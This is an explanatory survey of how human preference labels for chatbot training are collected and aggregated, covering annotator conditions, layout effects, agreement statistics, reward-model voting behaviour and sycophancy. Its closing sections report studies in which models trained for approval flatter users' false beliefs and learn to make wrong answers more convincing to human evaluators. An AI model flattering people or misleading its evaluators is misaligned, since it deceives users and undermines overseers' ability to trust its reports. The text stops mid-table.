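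They predict that strained annotators will favour answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and without conditions, mirror the user's emotions and delay any advice. Their audit looks for this pattern in what models write. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. The auditor collects at least five answers to each and calculates a set of measures, including

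(V + 1) / (R + 1)

where V is the number of sentences that affirm the user's feelings and R the number that move on to coping strategies or sources of help. Four sentences of the first kind and one of the second give 2.5. If developers had simply made a model warmer, the measures should rise on every topic. The strain hypothesis predicts a rise mainly for distressed users.

Even a clear result would not identify the cause, since a company may have wanted its model to comfort distressed people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept this. They present no data from annotators and no results from their planned pilot, which would only test whether the measures work. The pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3 8B. The model GPT-4o rated the new preference comparisons used to train Tülu, so the pilot can't compare people working under different conditions.

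A direct test would need records of what each annotator had seen, how long they had spent on it and what breaks they had taken. Preference datasets usually lack these records. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after researchers controlled for changes in topic, model and instructions.

### How the screen changes the label

The evidence on task design is stronger, because researchers can assign annotators to different designs at random. Survey researchers have long known that answers depend on the order of questions as well as their wording, especially when people give opinions. One reason is satisficing, or choosing an acceptable answer with the least effort instead of weighing every option. An annotator comparing two long essays might read only the opening paragraphs. Some survey respondents even give false answers to shorten the questionnaire.

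For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers gave everyone the same definitions but assigned each person to one of five layouts. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
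| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The highest and lowest figures for offensive language differ by about 670 labels in 9,000. Annotators used both labels least often on the single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Satisficing could explain this, since a person could tick one box and move on, but the experiment did not measure effort. In the last two layouts, annotators used each label more often when it came in the first round. Fatigue may have made them less careful in the second round, but by then they had also already seen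 every tweet.

Kern and colleagues also review a 2022 experiment by Beck and others, in which order mattered more. Annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The gap in the later experiment was in the same direction but was only 1.4 percentage points. Putting both questions on a single screen had opposite effects on offensive-language labels in the two experiments. In 2022 it produced the highest share of tweets labeled offensive, 40.0%, compared with 35.4% and 33.8% on two screens. Developers can't derive a fixed correction for a layout from these results, so they would have to test it on their own tasks.

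The differences carried over into models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model often used for classification, ten times on the labels from each layout, then tested the models on pooled labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (which gives offensive and inoffensive tweets equal weight) ranged from 0.772 for the single screen to 0.802. The models' predictions differed more than this small gap suggests. Chance-corrected agreement was between 0.68 and 0.75 when the single-screen model was compared with the others, and between 0.86 and 0.90 among the other four. Nobody knows which layout produced the most accurate labels, and hate speech may not have a single true definition.

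Earlier items can also affect how annotators judge later ones. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective ones in a row. This is one person's impression, but a run of bad chatbot answers might affect ratings in the same way.

Instructions can matter more than the choice of annotators. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 participants encouraged to draw on their lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for a control group of 44. The encouragement raised ratings by 0.28 among people with relevant experience and by 0.40 among those without it. Ratings from people with and without that experience differed by only 0.08 to 0.20. Higher ratings aren't necessarily better, so developers still have to decide what they want annotators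 to do.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that few AI researchers are trained in data collection and that survey research can provide that training. Their case is reasonable, but most of the numbers come from tasks such as labelling single tweets. It is still unclear how much screen design affects a choice between two chatbot answers.

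### Pay and working conditions

Payment by the task rewards satisficing. Suppose a comparison pays $1 and a careful reading takes four minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. Someone who glances at the answers for one minute earns $60 an hour. If careful readers pick the better answer 85% of the time and people who glance pick it 70% of the time, glancing halves the fitted score difference, from 1.73 to 0.85. (All these figures are invented.)

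Hourly pay removes this incentive. But *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that a vendor may set productivity quotas for hourly workers. A quota of 60 comparisons an hour would make everyone rush.

Studies disagree about whether higher pay improves the work. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) cites some that found better work at higher rates, one in which quality rose and then fell, and several that found no change. Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. In a proofreading experiment in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), performance bonuses improved the work, and so did simply paying more. The researchers note that many earlier studies used easy tasks, which people may do well even for low pay. These experiments varied the amount of money, so they don't show whether hourly pay produces better labels than payment by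 the task.

*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk. The lowest rate they would accept averaged $13.72 an hour. They said that higher pay and bonuses made them try harder, although some doubted that a promised bonus would arrive. One said that very high rates make workers rush to finish as many tasks as they can before others take them. The survey recorded what workers said about their effort and did not measure the quality of their labels.

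Conditions in content moderation and safety labelling can be much harsher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise public reports of repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, insecure contracts and pressure to keep working while distressed. The reports also describe vendors that charge far more than their workers take home.

There is much less public evidence about the people who compare chatbot answers. Some may work on both kinds of task for the same vendor, and others may see disturbing material in prompts about suicide or abuse. Researchers have measured how screen design affects labels, and they have also measured the effects of pay, with mixed results. Distress or insecure work could plausibly affect preference labels too, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't measure this directly, and the ethical case for better conditions doesn't depend on finding such an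 effect.

### Annotators who hand the task to a chatbot

People paid to write can save even more effort by asking a language model to do it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from those people had written for a 2019 study, then applied it to 46 new summaries. It flagged 21 (46%) at the usual threshold and 15 (33%) at a stricter one. At the stricter threshold it flagged none of the five summaries that workers typed without pasting anything, which suggests few false alarms. With so few summaries, though, the true share could be from about 20% to 61%.

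The next month, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger study on Prolific, similarly estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model. The researchers then divided 720 people among nine versions of the task. Asking people directly not to use a model, and showing the abstract as an image so they couldn't copy it, reduced the estimated share from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking people afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable. Of 31 people who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using it.

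Summaries flagged as a model's work kept more of the essential keywords than the others (40% against 31%), but they were also more alike. That might not matter to a developer who only wants good summaries, but one who wants to know how people write would unknowingly be training on a model's habits. When the researchers asked people directly not to use a model, the summaries that still looked human kept fewer keywords.

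Later evidence suggests that crowd workers still use language models. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed people using language models. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed it more often. The survey doesn't measure how many workers used models. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and others (2025), in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used models for open-ended questions. They also cite Westwood (2025), who found that a model's answers can pass standard quality checks.

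All these figures are for writing tasks. Choosing between two answers takes a single click, so a chatbot saves the annotator no typing, although it could save a lot of reading. Demonstrations and written reasons are more exposed to chatbot use. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a dataset of preference comparisons, asked annotators to justify 28% of their choices in writing. The researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor justifications, pasted them in or appeared to have used AI. In total, they removed more than 350 people who had failed several quality or performance checks.

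### Quality checks and other remedies

Many developers mix hidden test items, often called golden questions, into annotators' work and check the responses against answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using preference comparisons whose answers are highly certain. It also cites evidence that rewards tied to test items make workers more accurate. But annotators can defeat the test by sharing the answers. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) adds that good test items are expensive, because experts have to label them, and that a small set can lead developers to misjudge a worker.

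Test items can also reward conformity if the "known" answer is only a majority opinion. If annotators must match the expected answer on at least eight of ten test items, a careful annotator who agrees with the majority 95% of the time has a 99% chance of passing, while an equally careful one who agrees 70% of the time has only a 38% chance. The same rule excludes 95% of people who answer at random, so the developer may think it works well even though it also removes most of the careful dissenters. Test items are safer when one answer contains a demonstrable error.

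Attention checks ask something unrelated to the task, such as the third word on the page. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* warns that annotators can easily recognise them, pass them and still do the real work badly. Checks that are too strict exclude people who were paying attention. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) says its own checks may have been too sensitive, and calculates that only 4.6% of 564 participants failed more than one. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) used no attention checks, citing evidence that some people fail them on purpose because they resent being controlled, and that checks can leave young and less educated people under-represented.

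Some direct evidence favors clearer instructions. *DialCrowd 2.0* reports that showing workers examples and counterexamples, with explanations, has improved data more than test items have. In slides on data collection, Eckman (2025) recommends writing instructions at an eighth-grade reading level, trying out the instructions and the screen before the project starts, and fully documenting both. The layout experiments support trying out and documenting both, since nobody could have predicted the results from the definitions alone.

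Random order keeps drift in an annotator's standards from favouring one group of items. If an annotator grows harsher during the day and sees one model's answers in the morning and another's in the afternoon, the second model will look worse. Shuffling spreads the harshness over both models, but the annotator still grows harsher, so the overall level of the scores can still be wrong. If each person gets a different order, two annotators will also see the same item after different items, which may add to their disagreement.

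Signs of tiredness after an hour are a reason to try giving labelers a break before then, but a developer would have to compare labels from people with and without breaks to learn how much breaks help.

Checks that compare annotators with one another would not reveal a problem they all share. If almost everyone on a shift is tired and favours the soothing answer, agreement will be high, and anyone still reading carefully will look like an outlier.

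## What does disagreement between annotators mean, and what happens when it is averaged?

Developers often treat agreement between annotators as a measure of data quality. When two annotators choose different answers, one may have made a mistake, but they may also have understood the request differently or want different things from a chatbot. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score and treats any choice of the lower-scored answer as noise. If the annotators really do disagree, training the model combines their choices by a voting rule that nobody deliberately chose.

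### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label alike. It can be high just because one label is common. In an invented example, two annotators check the same 100 answers and each marks five as harmful, but only one answer is on both lists. Their raw agreement is still 92%, because neither marked 91 of the answers as harmful.

| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: harmless |
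|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: harmful** | 1 | 4 |
| **First annotator: harmless** | 4 | 91 |

They agree on 92 answers out of 100. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement they would reach if each used the two labels just as often but handed them out at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each mark 95% of answers as harmless and 5% as harmful, by chance they would both say "harmless" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and "harmful" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, a total of 90.5%. Kappa adjusts for this chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. If the annotators actually agree on 92% of answers, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. If each had marked half the answers as harmful, the same 92% would give a kappa of 0.84. Weighted versions of kappa, for scales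 with several steps, count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

The early RLHF projects reported raw agreement. Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group, whose judgements were not used for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic reported that its researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time, which it called poor. It had selected the workers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model, without checking their agreement. If chance agreement was 50%, the three figures correspond to kappas of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26.

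Newer figures vary even more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons. In *SHARD* (2026), three crowd workers compared each of 50 pairs of answers, and their agreement on helpfulness was 0.48. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people assessed 900 chatbot answers, and each person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.320.

These numbers come from different tasks, and filtering can change them a great deal. The public version of HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, leaves out comparisons on which annotators disagreed strongly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, put them back and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. Kappa is hard to interpret without knowing what the developer discarded before calculating it.

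*SHARD* also reports that all three workers chose different labels on only one pair in 50. This is weak evidence of agreement, because three different labels require one vote for each answer and one for a tie. Workers who tossed a coin between the answers and called a tie 2% of the time would choose three different labels on only about 3% of pairs.

### Why annotators disagree

An agreement rate of 72.6% could arise in several ways. All the annotators might share the same preferences but choose the wrong answer by mistake 16% of the time. They might make no mistakes, with 16% of people preferring the less popular answer in each pair. Or they might agree completely on 45% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Collecting more labels per pair would help a developer in the first case, but in the second it would only measure the size of the minority more precisely.

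Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets with several judgements per pair of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. They then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one for a pair.

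| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |
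| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Some of these disagreements arise because annotators miss an error or judge its seriousness differently. Others arise because annotators lack context. For example, one user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One answer was a description of the server as robust and scalable, and the other was a command prompt ready for input. Only the user could say which was right. Annotators have the same problem when judging technical depth, since the best explanation of Schrödinger's cat depends on how much physics the reader knows.

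Differences of taste are the most common cause of disagreement in the table. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Disagreements about refusals more often involve values. When a user asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one answer listed some and the other was that none were acceptable.

The table omits unclear instructions to annotators, which can matter a lot. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, 70 full-time crowd workers judged whether answers were harmful. The researchers and the workers had different ideas of what made an answer to a harmful question harmless, and the researchers traced this to their own oversimplified criteria. They changed the criteria and discussed cases with the annotation team almost daily. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The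 researchers accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%, so the workers may partly have learned to give the answers the researchers wanted.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than errors, which their evidence makes plausible but doesn't establish. They inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and a difference in length is easy to see whether or not it influenced anyone. When three of the researchers sorted the same pairs, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. Carelessness alone could also produce a figure as high as 39%. If four annotators shared every preference and each made an error 12% of the time, they would still disagree on about 40% of pairs. The pairs with strong preferences on both sides, 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, are harder to explain as errors.

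### Who judges what

If disagreement reflects values, people with different beliefs should give different labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five used African American English and five contained swearing. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs.

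People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and less offensive (−0.51). More conservative participants also found these posts less offensive (−0.37) and were more likely to see African American English as toxic. The link with racist beliefs is unsurprising, since the scale includes denying that racial inequality exists, and someone who denies this is unlikely to call a post racist. The same link appeared in a smaller, more realistic study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post.

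Participants' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did. On average, Black participants rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts at 3.85 out of 5, and white participants at 3.59. The reported effects imply that race explains about 1% of the variation between people in these ratings, political leaning about 14% and racist beliefs about 26%. A developer who balances annotators by race could therefore still recruit a group whose beliefs are very one-sided.

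Annotators are similarly divided about safety. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They removed 19 people for working too fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgements per conversation. About 60% of the judgements were "safe" and a third were "unsafe". A second set of 990 conversations had 60 to 70 judgements each, from people in India and the United States.

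Most projects use only three to five annotators. If 40% of people consider a conversation unsafe, a majority of a random panel of five will call it unsafe 32% of the time, so the label depends on who happens to be on the panel.

Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement within racial and ethnic groups. Latine participants had the highest agreement by a standard reliability measure, but white participants had the highest by the share who chose the most popular label. The researchers say more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from noise.

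PRISM, in which people rated chatbots' answers, covers more of the world. Its participants were born in 75 countries and included samples meant to match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. All spoke English, and the group still leaned white, Western and educated. In late 2023 they held 8,011 conversations with 21 models about their values, controversial topics or subjects of their choice.

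Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the models depended on whom they asked and what the conversations were about. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. Even the most popular model among American participants was the favourite in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, usually alongside three others.

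Much of the variation lies within countries. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, researchers at Meta and elsewhere surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. Three differed in their values, for example traditional, secular or balanced between the two, and the fourth was a model's default. The average person leaned towards the balanced answers, but every country had a substantial number of people in every part of the range.

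Ordinary preference data would hide much of this disagreement. By default, 21 language models wrote answers in English whose values matched only 41% of people's preferences. Annotators can't express a preference for a religious reply to someone who is grieving if all four answers are secular. An agreement rate therefore also depends on how much the answers differ in ways that people care about. When the researchers asked one model for four answers that represent diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

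Two further studies suggest that group membership explains little of the variation in labels. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexism in tweets, 92% of the variation came from the tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and everything unexplained. Even so, the odds that an annotator from Africa would label a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those in the comparison group, which would turn a 50% chance into about 6%. A gap that large can explain little of the total variation if the group is small. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how individuals would rate texts. Adding demographic attributes made almost no difference to predictions for people whose ratings the models had never seen.

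### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's choice but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, beliefs or reading of the instructions. They worked out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns when it has to fit everyone's choices with one score per answer.

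Suppose 60% of annotators rank answer A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and C by the same margin, while everyone prefers B to C. The average win rates are

A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6

B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7

C: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

A wins both of its comparisons, but B has the highest average. If the data contain equal numbers of each pair, the reward model also ranks B first. With A's score set at 0, B scores 0.31 and C scores −1.24.

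| Choice | Share of annotators | Share the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model wrongly predicts that B will usually beat A, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. Once training has reduced the loss as far as it can, a small change to any one score makes no difference to the loss, which happens only if each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For A, 0.42 + 0.78 and 0.6 + 0.6 both equal 1.2. For B, 0.58 + 0.82 and 0.4 + 1.0 both equal 1.4. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the answer with the most actual wins, B, must end up with the highest score.

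This is the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives points according to rank. With three answers, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. A hundred annotators would give A 120 points, B 140 and C 40, in proportion to the average win rates.

Engineers adopted the Bradley–Terry formula to describe choices that reflect one set of scores plus random errors, not as a voting rule. When that description is accurate, the best answer wins most comparisons against any other answer and also has the highest average, so nobody has to choose a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking is also correct when hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every answer. But when annotators want different things, the formula determines whose preferences prevail.

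B may be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of annotators rank A last. But B wins only because the data includes C. If annotators with the same opinions had compared only A and B, A would have won. The outcome also depends on how often each pair appears, which in RLHF depends on which answers the model writes.

Training can then enlarge B's lead. If the brake is as strong as in the earlier example of stressed annotators, a lead of 0.31 multiplies the odds that the model writes B instead of A by 21.

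Real data show a similar effect when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict average helpfulness scores on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. The model's scores for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on which was better, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most called a tie. A policy trained on these scores therefore has almost as much incentive to take sides when annotators are divided as when they agree.

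Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. 80% of the students come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose including the information makes each high-income student worse off by 1 unit and each low-income student better off by 10. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the information out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

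Annotators who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 60% who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A comes first with 0.6. Paid annotators rarely have a reason to do this, but a group of users who want to change a chatbot might.

The proof assumes unlimited data, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that each answer's score can change without affecting the others. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous range of answers and keeps changing as it learns. The Borda result is therefore a better guide to how reward models tend to behave than to the ranking in any particular dataset.

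### What to do with the disagreement

One alternative to averaging is to keep the whole distribution of labels. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict an average and a spread for each answer. On MultiPref, the new model predicted annotators' choices as well as a standard one did (66.4% against 66.3%). When given one pair of answers that strongly divided annotators and one pair on which they agreed, it identified the divided pair 61.5% of the time. The standard model did so 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

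Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread to make a reward model more cautious. In half of the comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 data, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. A standard model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. For one of their distributional models, the figure was 32.1% when they ranked answers by average score and 13.4% when they ranked them by close to the worst score each might receive. With the second method, the model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, two points below the standard model's.

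A developer who knows the distribution of scores still has to decide how to use it, because the chatbot must write one answer. Ranking answers by their worst likely score gives the unhappiest annotators nearly a veto. That may be sensible for instructions on making weapons, but it would be a bad rule for information about the Pell Grant, which slightly annoys most users and so has a poor worst score, however much it helps the rest.

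Developers could instead model each annotator or group separately, and give different users different answers. Groups are a weak basis for this because people vary so much within them, and *Beyond Demographics* found that demographics helped little in predicting a stranger's ratings. A model that assumes a user's views from their country or race will often be wrong, and may be insulting. Modelling individuals avoids the stereotype but requires many labels from each person. The median annotator made 67 comparisons for Community Alignment and 19 for PRISM. Even a perfect model of an individual wouldn't settle what a chatbot should do when its answers affect other people. Someone who sees nothing wrong with racist posts may want a chatbot that writes them, but the people those posts target have no say in that user's settings.

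The remaining option is to decide whose judgement should count. For the 350 DICES conversations, Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority label with a safety expert's label, which five other experts had checked. The two labels differed on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed. But they write the company's safety guidelines, so they may instead have applied rules that the public doesn't share.

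A representative sample avoids handing the decision to specialists, but it doesn't remove the choice of whose preferences count. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each picked the model they rated highest, then calculated how much other people liked that model. Small panels were more likely to pick a poor model, and panels of American men made worse choices for the population than mixed panels did. However, panels of 100 white Americans produced slightly higher average satisfaction across the population than representative panels of the same size, while leaving non-white participants worse off.

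## What does a model learn when it is trained to win human approval?

Training on human feedback favours whatever the raters score highly, including answers they score highly by mistake. The best-studied result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

### How selection magnifies an error

Suppose that when a user states a false belief and asks a chatbot to comment on it, 60% of the model's answers correct the user, 30% are vague and 10% warmly agree. The reward model scores a correction at 1 and a vague answer at 0.5. It scores an agreeing answer at 0.5 if the annotators made only random errors, but at 1.5 if they tended to favor agreement. The developer then uses best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

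| Answers written (N) | Correct, if errors were random | Correct, if annotators favoured agreement | Average score, if annotators favoured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 84% | 72% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 97% | 65% | 1.17 |
| 8 | over 99% | 43% | 1.28 |
| 16 | over 99% | 19% | 1.41 |

Random errors largely cancel out, so corrections keep their lead. A bias towards agreement gives the selection something to find. With two answers, selection mostly discards vague ones and accuracy improves. With 16, at least one answer agrees with the user 81% of the time, and it wins. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. (Random errors can still do harm when data are scarce, because a reward model may learn accidental patterns from them.)

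Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far the ideal policy moves under the usual brake, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If a share p of the starting model's answers agree with the user, that share changes by

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / m

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over the other answers, and m is the average over all answers, where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the brake. In the example, a brake of 0.5 gives m₁ = 20.1, m₀ = 5.8 and m = 7.3, so agreement rises by 18 points, from 10% to 28%. Agreement reaches 54% with a brake of 0.25 and 96% with a brake of 0.1. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training usually has little agreement to amplify.

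A bias in most comparisons isn't always enough to start this process. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model would then score agreeing answers 0.09 lower than corrections on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection made a chatbot more sycophantic as N grew, while on the rest it made the chatbot less sycophantic. These results suggest that optimisation pushes towards the truth more often than away from it,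 though the percentages might differ for answers written without instructions to agree or disagree.

### What annotators rewarded

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this bias in 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowd workers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these features predicted the workers' choice in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

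Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, as no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points (a Bradley–Terry score difference of 0.24). Annotators also favoured truthful answers. Because GPT-4 supplied the descriptions and the study only observed past choices, it can't show that agreement itself caused people to prefer an answer.

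In a second, more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write a persuasive, sycophantic answer endorsing each one. They compared this answer with a bare correction and with a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

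Five crowd workers without internet access also compared each sycophantic answer with a correction that included an explanation. They mostly chose the correction, but did so less reliably on harder misconceptions. The comparison favoured the sycophantic answers, because the researchers picked each one from 4,096 drafts and did not select the corrections this way. It therefore shows what annotators might face after heavy optimisation more than what they ordinarily see.

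The crowd workers also didn't necessarily hold the misconceptions, so the test measured their ability to recognise a falsehood more than their liking for agreement. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more, since they may believe the mistake in the question. That would make users' feedback riskier than annotators', but the researchers haven't tested it.

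The chatbots of 2023 easily backed down when users challenged them. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from successive stages of training to see when this behaviour appears. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. When the user named an alternative, most of the versions with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

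Training for human approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic after the imitation stage, before its reinforcement learning started. They argue that reinforcement learning would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalised it, but the sycophancy remained.

### Does training make mistakes harder to catch?

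Agreement is fairly easy to see, but a model could also win approval by making its errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two small models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems.

For the reading task, 35 people from Upwork had three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens and decide which of two answers was right, with the model arguing for one of them. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. People earned more money for correct judgements. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions. For the questions that both versions got wrong, they calculated how often people accepted a wrong answer.

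| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

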